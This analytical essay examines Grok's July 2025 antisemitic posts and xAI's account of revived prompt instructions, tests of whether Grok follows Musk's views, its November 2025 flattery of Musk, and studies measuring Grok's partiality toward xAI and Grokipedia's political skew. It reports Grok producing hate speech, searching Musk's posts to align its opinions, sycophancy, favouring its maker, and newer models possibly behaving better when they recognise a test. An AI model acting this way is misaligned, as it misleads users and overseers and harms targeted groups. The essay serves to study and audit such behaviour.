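The partial record also misled people. Reporters who looked at GitHub that Tuesday found a suspicious new line about political incorrectness, and then saw xAI delete it. NPR wrote that Grok's behaviour "appeared to stem" from the weekend update, a natural conclusion from the evidence available. xAI did not disclose until four days later that other text had been involved.

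Willison called the manual process "clearly not adequate for the job". The automatic updates he proposed would deal with forgetfulness and delay and make it much harder to secretly edit the prompt file.

They might not have caught the July error, however. According to xAI, nobody edited the bot's prompt file on 7 July. Upstream code attached extra text to the prompt, so even a perfect automatic copy of the file would not have included it. To catch such a change, xAI would have to publish the assembled instructions in the form the model receives, leaving out users' posts and other private material. This is stricter than what Willison proposed, but it would be the natural way to carry out his idea. It would have shown the revived lines to anyone who looked on the night of 7 July.

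Another check is to ask Grok for its prompt, but this seemed to be getting less reliable that month. A user of Grok 4 Heavy, the $300-a-month version, reported that it refused to show its instructions. Willison first took this as a departure from xAI's stated policy of leaving prompts unprotected, then added that the cause might be a display fault on the site.

### What the competing explanations can account for

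The revived instructions are the best explanation for the timing of the worst posts, and they also explain why the trouble was mostly confined to X. The private Grok app reportedly behaved normally, and xAI said that no other service using its models was affected. But the instructions cannot explain the reply about Hollywood on 5 July, two days before the update. Aaron Reichlin-Melnick of the American Immigration Council wrote on X that Grok had already used the "every damn time" phrase hundreds of times, and he blamed prompts from a few days earlier.

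By itself, the published "politically incorrect" line is a weak explanation for the posts. It was in place for more than a day before the worst of them, and there was no comparable outbreak after xAI restored it, although by then xAI had also changed the filter, the surrounding code and the model. thezvi was very confident that adding the line to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini would not have produced anything similar. He wrote this before xAI disclosed the revived instructions, so his judgement applies only to the published line.

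The published line may still be connected to the Hollywood reply, in which Grok called the claims about Hollywood "substantiated" and wrote that critics "substantiate" them. These unusual word choices resemble the condition that claims be "well substantiated", which did not appear in the public prompt until the next day. This small clue may mean that xAI had begun using the instruction before publishing it.

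Solomon Messing, a research professor at New York University who used to work at Twitter, thought a change in training was a more likely cause than a change in the prompt. In Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'*, he said that a company would normally prevent hateful answers through post-training, which includes human feedback, or with a model that detects hate speech. He compared relying on one line of a system prompt to "attaching the wings to a plane with duct tape". He too was speaking before the apology, but his point about safeguards still holds, because a bot that invokes Hitler after receiving a few bad lines has few other safeguards.

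Some reporting supports him. Tangermann's *Elon Boasts of Grok's Incredible Cognitive Power* reports that a person who had worked closely with Grok's models told The Information that the underlying model probably had no Nazi tendencies, but that the new version on X seemed to lack basic controls that developers usually add after pretraining. Walls suspected that xAI had quietly put Grok 4 on X before its launch. His evidence, described in Read's *Will the real MechaHitler please stand up?*, was a reply in which Grok answered a question about Jeffrey Epstein in the first person as Musk. Grok 4 turned out to identify with Musk in other ways, so the guess is reasonable, but one strange reply cannot establish which model wrote it. If the bot ran on a different version from the private app, the app's good behaviour is much weaker evidence about the bot's model.

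Cooper (2025) offers a bolder theory based on emergent misalignment, in which training a model in one kind of bad behaviour leads to others. Researchers had found that a model trained to write insecure computer code also began praising Hitler and telling users to kill themselves. Cooper argues that chatbots sound "woke" because developers train them to be kind and truthful, and that training one to be anti-woke therefore also makes it racist and cruel.

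The mechanism is real, but the theory is too broad. xAI's raters had been rewarding less "woke" answers for months without Grok praising Hitler, and a person can reject progressive views on taxes or gender without being cruel or dishonest. Whether training against those views damages a model's other values presumably depends on the examples. Training mostly on contemptuous posts from X would clearly be dangerous, but nobody outside xAI knows what examples it used.

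Musk's description of Grok as "too compliant" fits many of the exchanges. Users plainly goaded Grok, and Messing agreed that it is hard to fully protect a model against deliberate manipulation. But Grok made some of the Nazi references without being asked. Musk also did not mention why Grok was so compliant. By xAI's own account, the company had told it to match its users' tone. The reinstated instruction to mention any backstory could help explain the material Grok volunteered, though xAI did not list that instruction among the causes.

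xAI also claimed that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model". This is plausible if it means only that the 7 July update did not change the model's weights, but wrong if it means that the model played no part in the result. None of the eleven instructions mentions Jews, surnames or Hitler, so those references came from associations the model had learned in training.

The ablations could not have ruled out the model as a cause either. In the notation used earlier, xAI compared p(answer | s, r, u; θ) for different prompts s while keeping the weights θ the same. That shows which lines triggered the behaviour in this model. To find out whether the model was unusually easy to trigger, xAI would have to keep the eleven lines the same and change θ, for example by giving the lines to an older Grok or a competitor's model. If the instructions were old, then Grok had presumably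 run on them before without calling itself MechaHitler, so either xAI had never used them in this combination or something else had changed in the meantime, and the model is an obvious candidate.

On the day of the apology, Musk pointed to the model as a source of the problem. Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* reproduces a post in which he wrote that it was "surprisingly hard" to avoid both a "woke" Grok and MechaHitler. He had "spent several hours trying to solve this with the system prompt", but there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". Musk's and xAI's statements are compatible if the revived lines triggered the antisemitic posts and the training data had made the model susceptible, but together they are much less reassuring than xAI's alone. Musk's post is also unusually direct evidence that he personally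 works on Grok's instructions.

Most likely, then, the update set off the worst of the posts in a model that had weak safeguards and that xAI had already been pushing in this direction for several days. Only xAI could measure how much each of these contributed.

### Government reactions

Turkey blocked some access to Grok after the chatbot insulted President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan. Poland said it would report xAI to the European Commission after Grok, according to The Listener, directed vulgar abuse at Prime Minister Donald Tusk.

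Sixteen members of Congress from both parties wrote to Musk on 21 July to ask what tests xAI had run before the May and July updates, whether those tests had shown any sign of antisemitism, and, if so, why the company had gone ahead (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism*, 2025). The public statement of 12 July had not answered these questions.

Wired reported in August 2025 that the posts had also led the General Services Administration, which buys technology for US federal agencies, to drop a plan to offer them Grok. The administration later reached an agreement with xAI that lets agencies use Grok until March 2027 for a nominal 42 cents. The Pentagon, by contrast, awarded xAI a $200 million contract the week after the posts.

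## Tests of how far Grok follows Musk's views

Grok has not always agreed with Musk. It scored as moderately left in Rozado's 2023 test. *Is Elon Musk a good person?* (Morris, 2025) reported that in January 2025 Grok was telling users that Musk was not a good person, citing misinformation and labour practices at his companies. According to The New World, a user asked Grok that June to check Musk's claim that its answer on political violence was "objectively false", and Grok replied that it did not "fully agree" with him.

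Single answers prove little about whether Grok follows Musk's views, because people tend to share the surprising ones. Systematic tests exist, but they measure different things. A chatbot could give answers that match Musk's politics, on immigration for example, without protecting his company, or the reverse.

### Replaying old prompts

The New York Times published the most direct test of Grok's politics in September 2025. Its reporters took 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. They asked Grok these questions through the API, each time with a system prompt that xAI had previously used, The Decoder reported. Only the prompt varied, so it is the most likely cause of any consistent difference in Grok's answers.

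With the 11 July prompt, more than half the answers (at least 21) had moved right, particularly those about government and the economy. About a third (roughly 14) had moved left, most of them on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to the Times article, as quoted by FlowingData. xAI's first update after the antisemitic posts pushed the answers sharply left, and the company reversed this within days, according to heise online's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk’s recent "corrections"*.

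The reporters also put the questions to the API version without xAI's consumer instructions. Its answers were much more neutral, and close to those of ChatGPT and Gemini. This is good evidence that the prompt produced the slant. But other studies place ChatGPT and Gemini left of centre, so xAI could reply that its prompt corrects a left lean by moving answers nearer the middle.

That defence is reasonable for questions of value, such as how large the government should be, but not for questions with a factual answer. The Times asked Grok whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. With the prompt of 16 May, Grok avoided the question, saying that it could not answer "without neutral statistics". With the prompt of 6 July, it wrongly said that the left "has been associated with more violent incidents". Statistics on this do exist, and they attribute more incidents to the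 right.

The same example shows a limit of replaying prompts. The live @grok bot answered this question correctly in June, but replaying the May prompt produced a refusal to choose. The live bot also uses the thread and retrieved posts, which a replay may not include. A replay can therefore show what a prompt tends to do, but not exactly what people on X read. Replays also require the right prompt, and the published history lacks at least one of the lines that xAI blamed for the July outburst.

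### Musk's complaints and the changes that followed

The replays show that xAI's edits changed Grok's answers, but not who asked for the edits. The evidence that Musk did is largely their timing. In the political violence case, xAI added the new prompt lines a few weeks after Musk complained.

In the other well-known example, a user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilization, and it answered misinformation and disinformation. On 10 July Musk replied, "Sorry for this idiotic response. Will fix in the morning", as Latin Times reported. By morning Grok's answer was low fertility rates, according to WBUR's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025). Musk had already called falling birth rates the biggest threat, though The Daily Beast notes that he had said the same of empathy and Democratic state judges.

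Musk probably had the answer changed. He promised a fix by morning, the answer had changed by then, and two days later he wrote that he had spent hours working on the system prompt. But there are other possible explanations. xAI had launched Grok 4 the night before, and a new model may answer differently. None of the prompt lines that reporters quoted from that week mentions birth rates. Grok can also read X, where Musk's complaint about the answer was circulating widely by then. If Grok searched Musk's posts before answering, the complaint could have changed its answer without any edit by xAI.

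The reported cases are also a biased sample, because a complaint from Musk about Grok makes a better story when a change follows. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University whom eWeek quotes from the Times, said that Musk wants to control Grok but that "every day you see Grok completions that are critical of Elon". Measuring Musk's influence properly would require listing all his public complaints about Grok and asking it each disputed question repeatedly before and after the complaint.

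### Grok 4's searches for Musk's posts

Within two days of Grok 4's release, users noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's opinion before giving its own. Grok 4 is a reasoning model, which works through intermediate steps before answering, and the app displayed a version of those steps. When the data scientist Jeremy Howard asked it for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine, a caption read "Considering Elon Musk's views". Gizmodo reported that Grok drew on 29 of Musk's posts and 35 web pages and answered "Israel".

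Willison paid for a subscription and reproduced this on his first attempt. Grok searched X for posts from Musk's account that mentioned Israel, Palestine, Gaza or Hamas, reasoned that his stance "could provide context, given his influence", and also answered "Israel". For another user, it searched for its own earlier statements instead and answered "Palestine".

The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) lists abortion, immigration and the First Amendment as other topics on which Grok searched for Musk's views, but it did not do so when asked about the best type of mango. AFP's *Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers* (2025) confirmed that Grok looked up his position when asked whether humans should colonise Mars. That search is easier to defend, since Musk runs the company best known for wanting to colonise Mars. He has no special authority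 on Israel, and Engadget's *Grok 4 reportedly checks Elon Musk's views before offering its opinion* quoted one set of displayed steps that gave a different reason for consulting him: "As Grok, built by xAI, alignment with Elon Musk's view is considered".

Willison doubted that a secret instruction told Grok to consult Musk's views. Grok readily recited its system prompt, which told it to look for sources representing "all parties/stakeholders" on controversial questions. Neither the prompt nor the search tool's instructions mentioned Musk. Willison's best guess was that Grok looked for Musk's views when asked for its opinion because it had information that it was Grok 4, built by xAI, and that Musk owned xAI. He thought there was "a good chance this behavior is unintended".

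Willison found support for his guess when he changed the question. Asked whom "one" should support, instead of whom "you" support, Grok ran five searches, ignored the one-word limit and produced a table comparing each side's arguments. A general instruction to follow Musk should have applied to both versions. But Willison's explanation concerns the prompt and doesn't address whether xAI's training had made Grok more likely to agree with Musk.

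xAI's first response pointed to the model as well. A comment that it added to the prompt by 13 July stated that taking preferences from the developers' public remarks was not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI", and that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works". On 15 July the company gave a fuller account, which broadly agreed with Willison's. Asked "What do you think?", Grok reasoned that an AI has no opinion, and then searched for what xAI or Musk might have said in order "to align itself with the company".

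The statement described a second fault that also arose because Grok lacked an answer about itself and took one from outside sources. Grok has no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the internet, found a viral meme about its own earlier posts, and answered "MechaHitler".

xAI added a line requiring that answers "stem from your independent analysis", and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. A separate edit, which Willison also reproduced, told Grok not to trust outside sources about its own identity or preferences, and to avoid searching for them. xAI later extended this ban to cases where the user asks for such a search.

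These edits address the searches, which users could see. A model trained on a lot of text by and about Musk could still side with him without searching, and then no search would reveal it. The July examples also don't show whether the searches changed Grok's answers, since it might have answered "Israel" anyway. A better test would be to ask Grok the same contested questions many times with its search tool on and off, and compare both sets of answers with Musk's stated positions.

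### The praise of November 2025

Four months later the @grok bot began to flatter Musk. It claimed that he was fitter than the basketball player LeBron James and smarter than Albert Einstein, and that he would beat Mike Tyson in a fight. Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise* reports that Grok also said it would have drafted him ahead of the quarterback Peyton Manning in 1998, and that he would make "a better communist than Joseph Stalin". In a reply that xAI deleted, Grok said it would vaporise Slovakia to save Musk's brain.

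On 20 November Musk wrote that Grok had been "manipulated by adversarial prompting into saying absurdly positive things about me", in a post that MobileSyrup (2025) reproduced. Adversarial prompting means wording a request to get a system to break its own rules. The explanation fits some of the exchanges, such as those about Musk and Stalin, in which users were plainly competing for the silliest result rather than trying to learn something.

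Musk's explanation fits other cases badly. One user simply asked who was the greatest person in modern history, and Grok named Musk. The Daily Beast noted that many of the prompts were similarly open-ended. Even where users did set a trap by asking about an absurd contest between two people, his account does not explain why Grok favored him, since it could have picked the other person.

xAI had released Grok 4.1 a few days earlier. In xAI's own tests, the new model's rate of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear, rose from 0.07 in Grok 4 to 0.19 with reasoning switched on and 0.23 without it, according to The Decoder. This may have contributed, but a model that only wanted to please its users should have backed down when they objected. MobileSyrup describes Grok doing the opposite. When people disputed one of its claims about Musk, it cited his youthful training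 in judo, karate and "no-rules street fighting". That looks more like partiality to Musk than deference to the user.

Asking the same ridiculous questions with another billionaire's name in place of Musk's would have been a simple and useful control. If Grok had lavishly praised whichever person the user named first, Musk would be largely right.

xAI deleted many of the posts and answered Engadget's questions with "Legacy Media Lies". By Friday 21 November, Grok had stopped replying to questions that compared Musk with other people, Moore reported. Whether xAI did this with a new prompt line or with a filter is unknown. The last known update to its published prompts dates from 18 November, so if it used a prompt line, that line never reached the repository.

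### Favouring the company

In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) tested whether models play down bad news about the companies that made them, a bias that is harder to notice than open praise. They collected 206 negative stories about seven AI companies, most of them from the New York Times and from links on the technology forum Hacker News. They then tested 21 models, three from each company, with 25 prompt templates. Some templates asked the model to summarise the story or judge whether its author was fair. Others asked how the story reflected on the chief executive, or whether to boycott the company.

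Other language models scored each reply from 1 to 5 for tone, content and completeness, with higher scores for replies kinder to the company. Finke and Casper did not tell these judges which model had written the reply. They averaged the three scores and fitted the equation

score = overall mean + model + story + judge + template + partiality × χ + error

where χ is ½ if the story is about the model's own maker and −½ if it is about another company. The other terms absorb ordinary differences: some models are kinder to everyone, and some scandals are worse than others. This matters for xAI, which had the most controversial coverage of the seven. What remains is whether Grok is kinder about xAI than one would expect from how it treats other companies and how other models treat xAI.

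Partiality ranges from −1 to 1. A score of 0 means no favouritism, and 1 means that a company's models are as favourable as possible about the company and as unfavourable as possible about everyone else. No usable product would come near 1. A score of 1 corresponds to four points on the judges' scale, so xAI's 0.148 is about 0.6 of a point per reply.

| Company | Partiality | 95% interval | Lowest and highest of its three models |
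|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 | 0.135 to 0.161 | 0.130 to 0.183 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 | 0.065 to 0.099 | 0.048 to 0.133 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 | 0.031 to 0.064 | 0.037 to 0.057 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 | 0.023 to 0.048 | 0.031 to 0.047 |
| Alibaba | 0.004 | −0.015 to 0.022 | −0.003 to 0.015 |
| Meta | −0.003 | −0.017 to 0.012 | −0.026 to 0.017 |
| Google | −0.011 | −0.025 to 0.002 | −0.025 to 0.000 |

The effect for xAI was about four times that for OpenAI. Finke and Casper registered their method in advance. They found no sign that the judges favoured their own makers. Accounting for which stories were too recent to be in a model's training data hardly changed the results.

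In one example, Grok 4.3 was given Willison's blog post about the searches for Musk's views and asked for advice on what to do about xAI. It recommended no changes and called the episode "a transient reasoning quirk that xAI detected, publicly acknowledged, and fixed". The post explains that users had detected it. Finke and Casper chose this reply because it was unusually favourable to xAI, so it isn't typical, but it shows how a small inaccuracy can benefit a company.

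For each of the four companies with a clear effect, the newest model was the least partial, though for two of them the margin was tiny. Grok 4.3 and the coding model Grok Build 0.1 both scored 0.130, and GPT-5.5 scored 0.031 against GPT-4o's 0.032. Grok 4.3 improved more clearly on Grok 4.20, which scored 0.183. The newest models may also score lower because they are better at recognising a test and behaving well during it. xAI has since released Grok 4.7, which could score differently.

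Finke and Casper reached the models through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many companies' APIs. They list system prompts for the judges but none for the tested models, so Grok apparently ran without xAI's consumer prompt. If so, its partiality toward xAI came from training, or possibly from the short prefix that xAI adds to API requests. This contrasts with the Times analysis, in which Grok became more neutral without the prompt. Removing the prompt may make Grok's politics more ordinary but leave its partiality toward xAI in place, although the Times tested older models.

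Finke and Casper leave open three possible explanations for this behavior. A company may have deliberately trained or configured its models to protect its reputation. It may have done so by accident, for instance by training them on internal documents in which employees write favorably about their employer. Or a model that can identify its maker may have developed the goal of protecting it without anyone intending this, perhaps because protecting the maker helps preserve the model.

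The last idea resembles Willison's explanation of the searches, but it would need to explain why Google's models, which presumably also know who made them, show no favouritism. The accidental route will become more relevant to Grok if Musk carries out his plan to train it on SpaceX's internal data. None of the three would show that Grok adopts Musk's opinions, since a model could defend xAI's handling of a scandal and still disagree with its owner about taxes.

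### Grokipedia and the politicians Musk supported

*Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026) compares biographies of 1,614 American politicians on Wikipedia and Grokipedia. It uses a classifier that estimates from each sentence whether the writer supports conservatives or liberals. The classifier rated Grokipedia's biography as more conservative than Wikipedia's for nine in ten Republicans, but for only about half of Democrats.

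This looks like favouritism towards Republicans, but Koch and Posztos found that ideology explains it better. For 1,022 politicians they had scores based on votes in Congress, which run from negative for liberals to positive for conservatives. As these scores rose, the apparent conservatism of the author rose 2.08 times as steeply on Grokipedia as on Wikipedia. The difference between the two encyclopedias comes to about

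shift to the right = 0.067 + 0.227 × ideology score

which is zero at a score of about −0.3. Politicians to the left of that point move further left, and everyone else moves right, including moderate Democrats. A liberal at −0.5 moves left by about 0.05 and a conservative at 0.5 moves right by about 0.18. So Grokipedia does exaggerate in both directions, as Koch and Posztos conclude, but it exaggerates conservatives more. They suggest that the model may write about each politician in the voice of that politician's supporters.

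One test of Musk's influence compared the biographies of 27 Republicans in races where America PAC, his political action committee, had spent at least $100,000 with those of 31 Republicans in similarly contested races without its money. The first group's biographies shifted right by 0.172 and the second group's by 0.156. The difference of 0.016 is well within what chance could produce, with a 95 percent interval from −0.039 to 0.072.

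The test covers so few politicians that it can rule out only a large bonus, more than half the shift that other Republicans get anyway. Campaign money is also a narrow measure of what Musk wants, since he might care much more about how Grokipedia treats transgender issues, or himself, than about a House candidate his committee supported. The classifier also cannot reliably distinguish an author who holds a view from one who describes it. Even so, if xAI were adjusting articles to help Musk's candidates, one would expect to see it here.

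### Detecting a changed prompt from the answers

The Times could replay old prompts because xAI had published them. In *Don't Change My View*, Kröger and Barkett (2025) tried a method that can detect a change without access to the prompt. They ask a model a fixed set of open-ended questions several times, then ask them again later. A second program turns each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and they compare the averages of the two batches. They then randomly shuffle the answers between the batches many times. If shuffling rarely produces averages as far apart as the real ones, the system has probably changed.

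They tried this on Grok 4 with its published prompt and with a version they had rewritten to give the model a conservative Christian worldview. The method detected the change in all 37 comparisons that included it and raised no false alarms in the other 13. All 37 tested the same fairly blatant change, so they do not establish that the method would catch other kinds of bias, or a mild preference for Musk's opinions.

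The method is also so sensitive that a typo in a prompt can trigger an alarm, and an alarm does not show whether the answers moved left, right or towards Musk. At the threshold they used, a daily test of an unchanged system would give about 18 false alarms a year. The method would work best as a signal for researchers to rerun a political test such as the Times's. To monitor the @grok bot this way, they would have to question it on X rather than through the API.
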